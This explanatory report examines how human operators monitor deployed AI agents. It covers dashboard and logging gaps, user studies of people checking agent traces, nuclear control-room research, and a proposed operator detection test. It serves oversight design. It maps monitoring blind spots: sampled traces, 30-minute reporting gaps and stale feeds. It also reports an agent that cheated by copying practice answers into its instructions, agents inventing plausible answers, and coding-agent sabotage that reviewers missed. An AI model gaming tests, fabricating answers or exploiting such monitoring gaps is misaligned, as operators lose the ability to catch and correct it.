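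Companies also discard records to save money, according to Snowflake, which is developing a product meant to make storing them affordable. Suppose the invented company keeps a random 10% of its traces. If the assistant leaks data in one run, there is a 90% chance that the company has no trace of that run. A program that selects traces at the start of each run can't keep a larger share of the harmful ones, because nobody knows yet how the runs will end.

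Dashboards show even less about safeguards. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined the interfaces of 22 agent systems. Many displayed the agent's steps, and many showed that it was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain its actions. Few showed whether the sandbox was still sound, for example by giving its age or any sign of a leak. Feng and colleagues want regulators to prioritize these displays because developers have little commercial reason to build them. They also warn that a poor measure of a sandbox's condition could give people false confidence.

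### How old the data is

The way GitLab's dashboard receives data depends on the coding agent. For Claude Code, the setup installs hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in the agent's work. For Cursor and Codex, it adds a background job that sends sessions every 30 minutes.

Suppose updates arrive at 10:00 and 10:30, and an agent receives five-minute grants one after another. Six grants (30 / 5) can begin and end between the two updates, or 600 across 100 such agents. If grants start at random times, about 83% (25 / 30) start in the first 25 minutes and end before the next update. In the earlier example, 100 agents received 2,000 grants an hour between them. If those grants lasted five minutes, about 833 of every 1,000 would begin and end between updates.

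GitLab's job sends session records, so an operator can learn from the 10:30 update about a tool call made at 10:07. The operator would need another record to see the temporary grant that allowed the call. A dashboard that instead copied the list of current permissions every 30 minutes would never show about 83% of these grants, because they would begin and end between copies.

Late data also gives an agent more time to do harm. The invented company needs 18 minutes to stop its assistant. When email approval is off and access is normal, the assistant can expose 6 records a minute, or 108 in that time, which is within the company's limit of 150. If the monitor received data only every 30 minutes, the company could take up to 48 minutes to stop the assistant, which could expose 288 records by then. With an average wait of 15 minutes, it could still expose 198. The reporting schedule alone would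 then push a state the company had accepted over the limit, so it would need a warning.

A display should therefore give the age of each source separately. At 10:17, it could read "Claude Code: last event 10:16. Cursor and Codex: complete to 10:00, next update due 10:30." A single "updated 10:17" label would give the time the page loaded, not the time the data covers. If the 10:30 update didn't arrive, perhaps because a developer had closed a laptop, the display should change to "unknown since 10:00" instead of still showing the old values as current. For Claude Code, the time of the last event can't distinguish an idle agent from a broken hook, because no events arrive in either case. A regular test event would distinguish them. A dashboard that copies permissions every 30 minutes should also warn that it may miss permissions granted for less time than that.

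The lines on Redpanda's graph, which it calls a "live map", show traffic over a period, 24 hours by default. At the invented company, staff connected the reminder agent to the shared notes at 09:00 on Tuesday and disconnected it at 17:00. If the agent read the notes through a tool server at 16:00, the graph would still show the line between them at 08:00 on Wednesday. At 09:01 on Tuesday, the dangerous path was open, but the graph would have shown no line unless the agent had already read the notes. If the system has no data for the past day, the view widens its period in steps, up to a year, until it finds some. It always shows the period, but an operator who overlooked the label could mistake months-old traffic for today's.

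Sentry notes that problems with agents often don't appear as errors, since an agent may retry a failed tool until it works or invent a plausible answer. It suggests having an AI agent read a selection of conversations every morning and file a ticket for anything new. A problem that began just after one review could go unreviewed for almost a day. If people read only the tickets, only programs would filter the monitoring data before it reached a person, which is a hazard that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

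### What NIST found

The government review *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) lists fragmented logging as a barrier to keeping AI services running reliably. Participants in NIST's workshops had trouble collecting logs from systems whose parts run in separate places. According to a paper cited in the review, communication delays also make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant.

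Those delays can make a dashboard show a hazardous combination of conditions that never occurred, or miss one that did. Suppose a dashboard reads the assistant's permissions at 10:00 and finds wide access, then reads the approval queue at 10:05 and finds it off. If the wide access ended at 10:02 and the queue went off at 10:04, the two never overlapped, but the dashboard would show both. Comparing the start and end times of each condition avoids both errors, provided that the clocks agree.

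NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside specialists and a larger one for members of its AI consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. The review reports more than 250 participants, but its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the comments come from notes, chat logs and shared documents. This method can show what practitioners find difficult, but not how often fragmented logs lead to a missed warning. Relatively few of the comments and papers concerned day-to-day operations, the category that includes logging. The workshops also took place before several of the features described above came out.

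Participants also disagreed about how often to monitor, or at least had no settled answer. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. The review lists a wider range of problems in this category than in any other, including a poor understanding of how people change their behaviour as they use an AI system, and too little use of the data companies already collect about usage. Most of these problems concern the users of AI systems rather than the operators who monitor the systems.

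The review doesn't test whether any dashboard helps an operator. GitLab claims its dashboard lets people investigate a session without piecing together several sources, and ServiceNow claims its dashboard helps customers reduce vulnerabilities. Neither company cites a study that measured these effects.

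## Experiments with people reading agent activity

Vendors cite no tests of whether their dashboards help operators. Researchers have run several small experiments on the related question of whether people can tell from the record of an agent's work if it made a mistake. In these experiments, better displays saved time and made people more confident, but there is no clear evidence that they helped people catch more errors.

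### Errors in plain sight

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, each with 12 participants. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. Its trace shows the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

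In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The results exclude attempts that ran out of time or had technical faults.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

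In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none reached the right answer. Washington State residents pay a different price, but only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state.

In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the basket, but the browser showed only two. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in the same way, because it showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's actual position. A dashboard should therefore distinguish what an agent reports from what another system has confirmed.

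Some participants had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study tested only one display, so it can't show how many of the errors a better one would have prevented.

### Three shorter displays

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The Citation display gave the answer and a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The Specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had completed.

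Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers with each display. They could still open the full trace.

| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

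Participants did best with the Specification display but took about a third longer. But each display had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so one unusually hard task could have changed the ranking. The times also include participants thinking aloud.

### Faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate

For the third study, the researchers added the Specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

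The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People who found an error did so about 41 seconds sooner with the new display. The typical spread was about 62 seconds, so g was −0.65 after the correction.

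| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one, which accounts for the small gain in accuracy.

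The change in confidence could be a problem for a company that asks reviewers how sure they are and sends doubtful cases to a second person. This process could work with the original display, because people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. With the new display, they were slightly more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, so the second reviewer would see few of these errors.

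These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. For confidence after a missed error, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Participants could search the web and often redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In one example, an agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the user could correct the location on the page itself. Such a tool is needed because only about a quarter of the steps in the 96 traces the researchers examined mattered for checking the answer.

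Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four of which were wrong. They checked half of the answers with HANSEL and half with an ordinary chat interface that had source links. Both interfaces included the full trace. Participants had to correct any wrong answers.

| Measure | Chat interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when participants were correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct, all tasks | 75.0% (42 of 56) | 82.1% (46 of 56) |
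| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% (17 of 28) | 67.9% (19 of 28) |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The gains in speed and confidence were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy wasn't. HANSEL may still have improved accuracy, since a real gain of seven points could easily fail to reach significance with only 14 participants. Some of the added confidence may therefore have been justified. But some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct.

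HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages, and it missed about one in seven that human reviewers considered relevant. Participants finished half of their correct HANSEL checks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 in the chat interface. Staying in the interface saves time but makes people less likely to come across a page that HANSEL missed.

Even the faster checks would be too slow to cover every action of a busy agent. At 130 seconds each, a person can check about 28 answers an hour. If the invented company's emails took as long to check, keeping up with the assistant's six emails a minute would require 13 full-time reviewers with HANSEL, compared with 17 without it.

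### Looking up facts in a trace

Of the displays tested on finished work, only AgentGUI produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and its test mostly involved finding information. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits a trace into an activity feed, a timeline, a list of files, a terminal view and a debugging view. The paper compares this interface with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same agent, which shows the same kinds of information.

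Eight people each read two traces, one in each interface. One trace showed an agent training an image classifier, and the other showed an agent improving the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions per trace about what the agent had done overall, how long its steps took, which files it produced, what it ran in the terminal and what went wrong.

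The eight participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. To test whether this could be chance, the researchers considered all 256 (2^8) ways of keeping or reversing each person's difference between the two tools. Only six give an average difference at least this large, so the p-value is 0.023. For questions about how long steps took, all eight people were faster with AgentGUI, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight people.

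Participants answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. Part of the 13-point gap may come from one person who scored 50% with the dashboard, since the other seven averaged about 84%. The researchers dropped one question after finding that it had no correct answer and accepted more answers to two others.

The quiz told participants where to find the relevant information. This made the comparison fairer to people who were new to both interfaces but removed the hardest part of an operator's job, which is deciding where to look. In one of the traces, the agent copied the answers to its practice questions into its instructions, against the rules, and scored 100% on practice but 42% on the real test. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many participants realised that the agent had cheated. Someone could correctly answer questions about how long a step took or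 which files the agent wrote without noticing the cheating.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offer an explanation for the missed errors in their second study. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the agent's process. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." If an agent follows the steps a careful person would, people tend to assume it carried them out correctly.

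A summary can make this worse because it keeps the steps but omits the details where errors occur. A flowchart for the aquarium task might read "find ticket prices, find pass prices, multiply by four visits, compare". Each step is sensible, but the chart looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

Ticks on a checklist can falsely reassure readers. The researchers wrote the Specification's checklist by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so they also ticked any requirement that the trace wrongly showed as met. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the higher confidence in the third study. An AI model filling in the checklist could make the same mistake.

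In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) found evidence of the same problem in a larger group. They gave 248 people an agent that planned and carried out everyday tasks such as payments and travel bookings. For three tasks the agent's plan was plausible but flawed, and many people trusted it. Letting people edit the plan or supervise each step didn't make them better at judging when to trust it. Editing improved one flawed plan but slightly worsened the three that were already good.

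In another experiment, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) directly compared a summary with the full reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes how they showed five groups of 25 people a model's answers to difficult science and maths exam problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and each group saw something different alongside them.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
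|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but showing the full reasoning made people more likely to accept an answer only when it was right. People were correct 60% of the time when they saw either the full reasoning or arguments for and against, and 56% of the time when they saw the summary.

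The summary's effect depended on what people already knew. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time were correct 52% of the time with the summary and 62% with the full reasoning. Those who said they knew the answer were correct 79% of the time with the summary and 64% with the full reasoning, although few responses came from this group. A summary may therefore help an expert who can check it from memory, but mislead someone who only half understands the task. These were exam questions, so the effect on operators could differ.

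### Why people still need the process

When the display left out the process and showed only the Specification, one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants found the context "very torn apart". Participants opened the full trace eight times with this display, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation. The Citation sometimes presented steps out of order, which made it hard to see whether an early mistake had spoiled the later steps. Participants liked the full trace least, but the eight who were asked to rank the displays for checking an answer put it first.

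A good compromise is a short overview in which every claim links to the exact step and evidence behind it. The new display in the third study worked this way, and people defended a wrong judgment by saying "the process looked reasonable" less often than in the second study. Links alone aren't enough, though, because people still missed nearly half of the errors.

The overview should also include what the agent assumed and what it failed to find. Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. The invented company's support assistant might assume that a member of staff will read an email before it goes out, which stopped being true at 10:00 on the Thursday of the recall. The dashboard could check this assumption against the approval queue's current setting.

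Missing evidence can be just as informative. In one of the traces Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent answered from memory without consulting any page about the question. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for that answer, which is an obvious reason to check it.

### Supervising several agents at once

People who run several agents also have to decide which one needs attention. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that plans how to divide programming work among agents, logs what they do and shows their status on a dashboard. The dashboard flags agents that have finished, hit an error, asked a question or become stuck. Sixteen developers worked on two small apps for up to 20 minutes each, once with the tool and once with their usual kind of coding assistant.

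| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress, out of 7 | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on, out of 7 | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
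| Interventions redirected the agent, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The developers completed tasks 63% faster and felt much better informed, but they didn't report significantly more control or more success at redirecting agents. Their awareness of individual agents also improved much less than their awareness of overall progress. One developer described the change as "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Checking each agent by hand had been tedious, but it kept people familiar with the details they needed to step in.

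The study doesn't show how much the dashboard contributed, because the tool also planned the work. Apart from the number of agents and the speed of work, the figures are the developers' own ratings, which can differ from what people would notice. Long and colleagues didn't ask for a systematic code review or measure how well people verified the agents' work. When asked which setup made verification easier, nine of the 16 developers saw no difference.

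In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people watch a single agent use websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with consent boxes already ticked. People could take over at any time, and their supervision helped the agent avoid more of the tricks. But supervising also increased their mental load and narrowed their attention, so they risked missing problems elsewhere on the screen.

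### From finished answers to live permissions

On the Thursday of the recall, a reviewer could judge every trace correctly and still miss the danger, because traces don't show current permissions and settings. None of these experiments tested whether people notice a dangerous combination of permissions and settings, so even a large gain in trace-reading accuracy would be little evidence that they can.

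Most of the participants who checked traces also worked with finished records, which did not change while they read. In the third Microsoft study, participants using the new display took an average of 221 seconds to reach a judgment. In the earlier example of 100 agents with temporary grants, about 250 permission changes would occur in that time, so an operator's conclusion could be correct about the state they examined but already out of date.

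In the experiments on checking answers, people also knew they were looking for errors, and at least half of the answers were wrong. An operator may watch for weeks without seeing a dangerous state and become less careful, as Anthropic's testers did after many permission prompts. A warning may not overcome this. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor explicitly warned them. To test a dashboard for operators, researchers would have to create dangerous combinations in a running system and measure how often people detect them, how many false alarms they raise and how well they understand what is happening.

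## Testing whether operators notice a dangerous combination

The closest evidence comes from nuclear power, where researchers have watched control room operators on ordinary shifts and tested new displays with licensed crews in simulators.

### How operators watch a plant

*Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) reports a field study in which researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for more than 200 hours. During quiet shifts, the operators kept adapting the control room to their needs rather than just waiting for a dial to move. They suppressed changes that meant nothing, made important readings stand out, and drew information from the displays that the designers hadn't planned for.

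Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) report in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* that the operators' main difficulty was working out which parts of a busy display deserved a closer look, rather than spotting faint warning signs on a calm one. Roth, O'Hara and colleagues describe some of the causes in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a report for the US nuclear regulator. A plant has so many thousands of components that, although each is reliable, many are broken or out of service at any moment, and operators have to allow for them when they read anything else. Displays also often gave a value without showing what it should be or what it had been recently.

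Operators had little trouble recognising abnormal situations, because designers had built the displays to reveal them. They had more trouble following important information during normal operation. The invented company was in a similar position on the Thursday of the recall, when nothing had failed.

Newer technology didn't remove the problem. In *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in a computer-based control room. The operators used much the same strategies as those in older control rooms. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, which apparently draws on the same observations, adds that operators in computer-based rooms need to know more about the interface itself.

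Designers who don't know about these habits can build displays that prevent them. Roth and colleagues describe early attempts to replace panels of alarm tiles with scrolling lists of messages. Operators had used the tiles to judge the state of the whole plant at a glance, because each alarm had a fixed place. The lists showed only a few alarms at once and in no fixed place, so the new systems failed.

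These were observations, so they can't show how often an active operator misses something. But they are a reason to give test participants time to learn the display and freedom to filter it, rearrange it and leave themselves notes. Otherwise, the test will measure people who can't work the way operators do.

### A display that makes limits visible

Ecological interface design shows on screen the limits that a system must obey, such as the conservation of mass and energy. A conventional display shows a diagram of the pipes and pumps with a number beside each. An ecological display of a condenser, which turns steam back into water, might put the heat lost by the steam next to the heat gained by the cooling water. If the two stop matching, the operator can see that something is wrong without knowing which part has failed, even if the designer didn't predict the fault.

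Burns and colleagues (2008) tested this idea on licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports how well the operators performed. The six crews came from a plant identical to the simulated one. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the results cover only the turbine operators because the new displays covered only the turbine side.

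Each crew had seven hours of training and then worked through six scenarios over two days, using three displays:

- **Traditional:** a computer version of the plant's original wall panels.
- **Advanced:** the same diagrams with small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings.
- **Ecological:** the new design, with the traditional displays available for the rest of the plant.

The alarms were the same in all three. Plant procedures covered the faults in three of the six scenarios. In every scenario, the first alarm came after 5 to 10 minutes, and until then the operator could detect a problem only by monitoring. The operator then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with it. An expert awarded points for actions that specialists had listed in advance.

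| Part of the scenario | Procedures covered the fault | No procedure covered the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first alarm | No clear difference | Better with the ecological display |
| After the first alarm | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The ecological display helped in one of the four cells. The researchers had also expected it to help people solve unfamiliar problems after the alarm, but it didn't. The pattern as a whole was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but each display had only six results in each cell. The expert also watched the crews at work, so probably knew which display they were using.

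Results on operators' awareness are mixed. Roth and colleagues report that the ecological display improved it in the scenarios without procedures. In *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (2007), part of the same research programme, Kwok also used six crews but found awareness only comparable to that with traditional displays. Kwok expected awareness to improve with more training.

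The one clear gain matters most here, because an operator of AI agents also has to notice an unfamiliar danger before any alarm. At the invented company, an ecological display could show the number of customer records the assistant could expose, as calculated in the hazard analysis, next to the company's limit. The number would have jumped at 14:00 on the Thursday. It would also have jumped if an unforeseen third change had opened the records, as long as the calculation included that route. This isn't guaranteed, because no law like the conservation of energy applies to agents.

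### Measuring awareness, workload and speed

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The best-known way to measure it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hide the displays and ask operators questions such as "Can the assistant send email without approval?" They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation.

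The freeze makes SAGAT unsuitable for live operations. The questions can also reveal what is being tested, since an operator who has just answered one about the approval queue will probably check it for the rest of the session.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators answer questions while they continue working, with their displays still visible. The method measures how quickly and how accurately they answer. But an operator may answer slowly only because they were busy, or correctly because they looked up the answer after hearing the question.

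*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the methods across 243 studies. SAGAT detected expected differences in awareness 94% of the time and SPAM 64%, though both predicted performance equally well. SPAM interfered with people's work in 40% of the studies that checked for interference. Endsley devised SAGAT, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

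To measure workload, many researchers use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Lau and colleagues preferred Halden's five-question scale, which they describe as more reliable in nuclear control rooms. Both rely on people's own judgement. An operator who never noticed the danger may report a low workload, so a low score is a good result only if detection was also good.

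Average detection time can favour the worse display if researchers leave out the misses. Suppose each dangerous state lasts ten minutes. Operators notice 5 out of 10 with display X, after an average of one minute, and 9 out of 10 with display Y, after an average of three minutes. X looks three times as fast, but if every miss counts as the full ten minutes, the averages become 5.5 minutes for X and 3.7 for Y.

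### Telling danger from safety

Accuracy alone is a poor measure because, if only 1 state in 1,000 is hazardous, an operator who calls every state safe will be right 99.9% of the time. Signal detection theory separates the *hit rate*, which is the share of hazardous states that the operator reports, from the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of safe states that the operator reports as hazardous.

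Both rates rise if a person becomes more cautious and reports more of everything. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well someone can tell the two kinds of state apart, whatever their level of caution:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who can't tell the states apart has equal hit and false alarm rates, and a d′ of zero. With 80% hits and 10% false alarms, z is 0.84 for the hits and −1.28 for the false alarms, so d′ is about 2.1.

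Reporting 80% of hazardous states and 10% of safe ones would be a respectable result in a laboratory, but it wouldn't be good enough in a real deployment. If 1 state in 1,000 is hazardous, 100,000 states include 100 hazardous ones and 99,900 safe ones. The operator reports 80 of the hazardous states and 9,990 of the safe ones, so only 80 of the 10,070 alerts are real, or about 1 in 126. The arithmetic is the same if a program raises the alerts.

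### Too many alerts

ISA-18.2 and similar standards for managing alarms in chemical plants and similar sites set rough limits on how many alarms one operator can handle. About six an hour is acceptable, and about 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood.

In the earlier example of 100 agents, permissions changed 4,000 times an hour. If 1 change in 1,000 creates a hazardous state, this happens four times an hour. With an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the operator would get about 403 alerts an hour, or 67 every ten minutes.

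Raising the alert threshold enough to bring the total down to six alerts an hour, with the same d′ of 2.1, would make the system miss about four out of five hazardous states. Keeping the hit rate at 80% within that limit would allow fewer than three false alarms an hour, a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. That requires a d′ of about 4.

Better displays alone are unlikely to achieve this, but a program can first remove the states that obviously can't cause harm. If a search of the data flows did this and 1 in 10 of the remaining states were hazardous, about 47% of alerts would be real at the original 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate.

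Designers can also remove alarms whose logic makes them misleading. Roth and colleagues describe a plant where any of 17 signals set off the alarm for a stopped emergency diesel generator. In an emergency, only three of those signals would stop the generator, but the other 14 still triggered the alarm. A dashboard that displayed "data leak possible" every time someone turned off the approval queue would have the same fault.

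### Four conditions instead of two

Let A be "the approval queue is off" and B be "the assistant can open every customer record". Everyone in this table would get a perfect score on an experiment that showed people some ordinary states and some with both A and B, then counted how often they spotted the danger.

| How the person decides | Alarm: neither | Alarm: A alone | Alarm: B alone | Alarm: both |
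|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts whenever the queue is off | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reacts whenever access is wide | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reacts to anything unusual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recognises the combination | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Only the last person understands the danger. The other three would raise false alarms whenever the company made one of these changes for a good reason, and colleagues would soon learn to ignore them. Trials with A alone and B alone are the only way to tell the four apart.

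Suppose people raise the alarm in 90% of trials when conditions A and B are both present, 70% with A alone, 10% with B alone and 5% with neither. Comparing "both" with "neither" gives an excellent d′ of 2.9. Comparing "both" with "A alone" gives only 0.8, so people are mostly reacting to A. Researchers should therefore calculate d′ against each of the three safe cases and judge the display by the lowest value.

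A participant could still pass all four conditions by counting unusual settings and raising the alarm at two. The test therefore also needs harmless pairs of unusual settings, such as the queue being off while the notes store makes an extra backup. It should also use several dangerous pairs, so that participants can't pass by memorising one.

### Running the test

Participants should be people who already run AI agents at work and had no part in designing the dashboard. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 60% to 80%, researchers need about 82 hazardous trials per display if all the trials are independent. If 24 operators each face four hazardous trials with each display, there will be 96 per display. Results from the same person tend to be similar, so a careful team would treat 24 operators as a minimum.

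Each operator works two four-hour shifts on different days, one with each display. Half the operators start with the new display. In each shift, a simulated company runs 100 agents and makes about 16,000 permission changes. Among these changes, the researchers stage the following events at unpredictable times, without telling operators how many to expect.

| Event | Number per shift | Correct response |
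|---|---|---|
| Neither condition, only a routine change | 4 | None |
| A alone | 4 | None |
| B alone | 4 | None |
| A and B together | 4 | Turn the queue back on, narrow the access or stop the assistant |
| Two unusual but harmless changes | 4 | None |
| B expires just before A begins | 2 | None |
| B appears to have expired, but an old token still works | 2 | The same as for A and B together |
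| The approval queue's data stops updating | 2 | Check the queue itself |

A test shift has only four dangerous combinations among 16,000 changes, but most operators would meet far fewer in a day. Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, describe long hours with little to do, followed by a sudden rise in workload, as typical of nuclear control rooms. A four-hour test can't reproduce weeks of boredom, so its hit rates will probably be higher than in real use. Once the dashboard is in use, the company could measure the difference by running occasional drills on a copy of the system.

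In the expiring setting, the two expiry events look almost the same in a list of grants, but only one is dangerous, because its token still works after the printed expiry time. Operators will miss that token if they trust the printed time, and will raise a false alarm about the other grant if they treat every recent grant as live. A good display should show the result of an access test so that operators can tell the two apart.

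In the stale-feed event, the dashboard still shows the approval queue as "on" after its data has stopped updating. Somebody has since turned the queue off in one of the two cases but not in the other. The operator can't tell the cases apart from the screen, so the right response in both is to answer "unknown" and then check the email system. The response form must offer that answer, or people will guess and some will be right by luck. The NRC has studied degraded displays in nuclear plant control rooms because they could affect operators' performance and therefore plant safety.

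The **comparison display** should be the one operators would otherwise use, with email settings on one tab and permissions on another. It must contain the same data and raise the same alerts as the new display, as at Halden, and operators need equal training on both. If the new display adds an automatic warning for A and B together, the researchers need a third version with the new layout but no warning, to tell whether the layout or the warning helped. The test should include some dangerous pairs that aren't in the company's table of forbidden combinations, because the Halden display helped only with faults that had no written procedure.

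The main outcome measures are the hit rate, the false-alarm rate for each kind of safe event, and d′. The researchers should also record the time until the system is safe again, counting misses in full, and whether the operator's action removed the danger. Operators should rate their workload at the end of each shift. The researchers should save freeze questions for a separate session after both shifts, so that the questions don't teach operators what to look for.

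The freeze questions can reveal why operators miss a dangerous combination. If an operator doesn't know that the queue is off, the display didn't make that clear. If the operator knows about both the queue and the wider access but sees no danger, making either indicator bigger or brighter won't help, and the display needs to show the consequence of combining them.

Even a good result would cover only one person and one screen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new control rooms using the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). Under this model, validation calls for full crews to use the complete design, including its procedures, in realistic simulated scenarios. Roth and colleagues recommend choosing scenarios known to challenge people and interviewing the crews afterwards.

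For the invented company, a crew would include the operator, the support manager who turned off the queue and the accounts team that asked for wider access. The scenario would end only when someone with authority to act had made the system safe. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders understood much of what was happening but let the run continue. A test of the display alone would have scored this failure as a successful detection.

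### Human oversight in research and law

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also treat monitoring as a signal detection task. They list three requirements: the right information must be available, people must notice it, and they must interpret it correctly. The stale feed tests availability. The single-condition trials mainly test interpretation, because someone who raises the alarm at A alone has noticed a real change but misjudged it.

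To act on a danger, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a workable intervention has to exist. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it.

Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several fields. They tried its planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, much as the support manager and the accounts team could. These trials show that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but not that operators who work under such a plan catch more problems.

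The framework responds partly to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems in use. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, avoid relying on the system too much, and override or stop it. The article doesn't set a minimum hit rate or a maximum number of false alarms. A company could use a test like the one above as evidence that its oversight works, but passing the test wouldn't by itself prove compliance.

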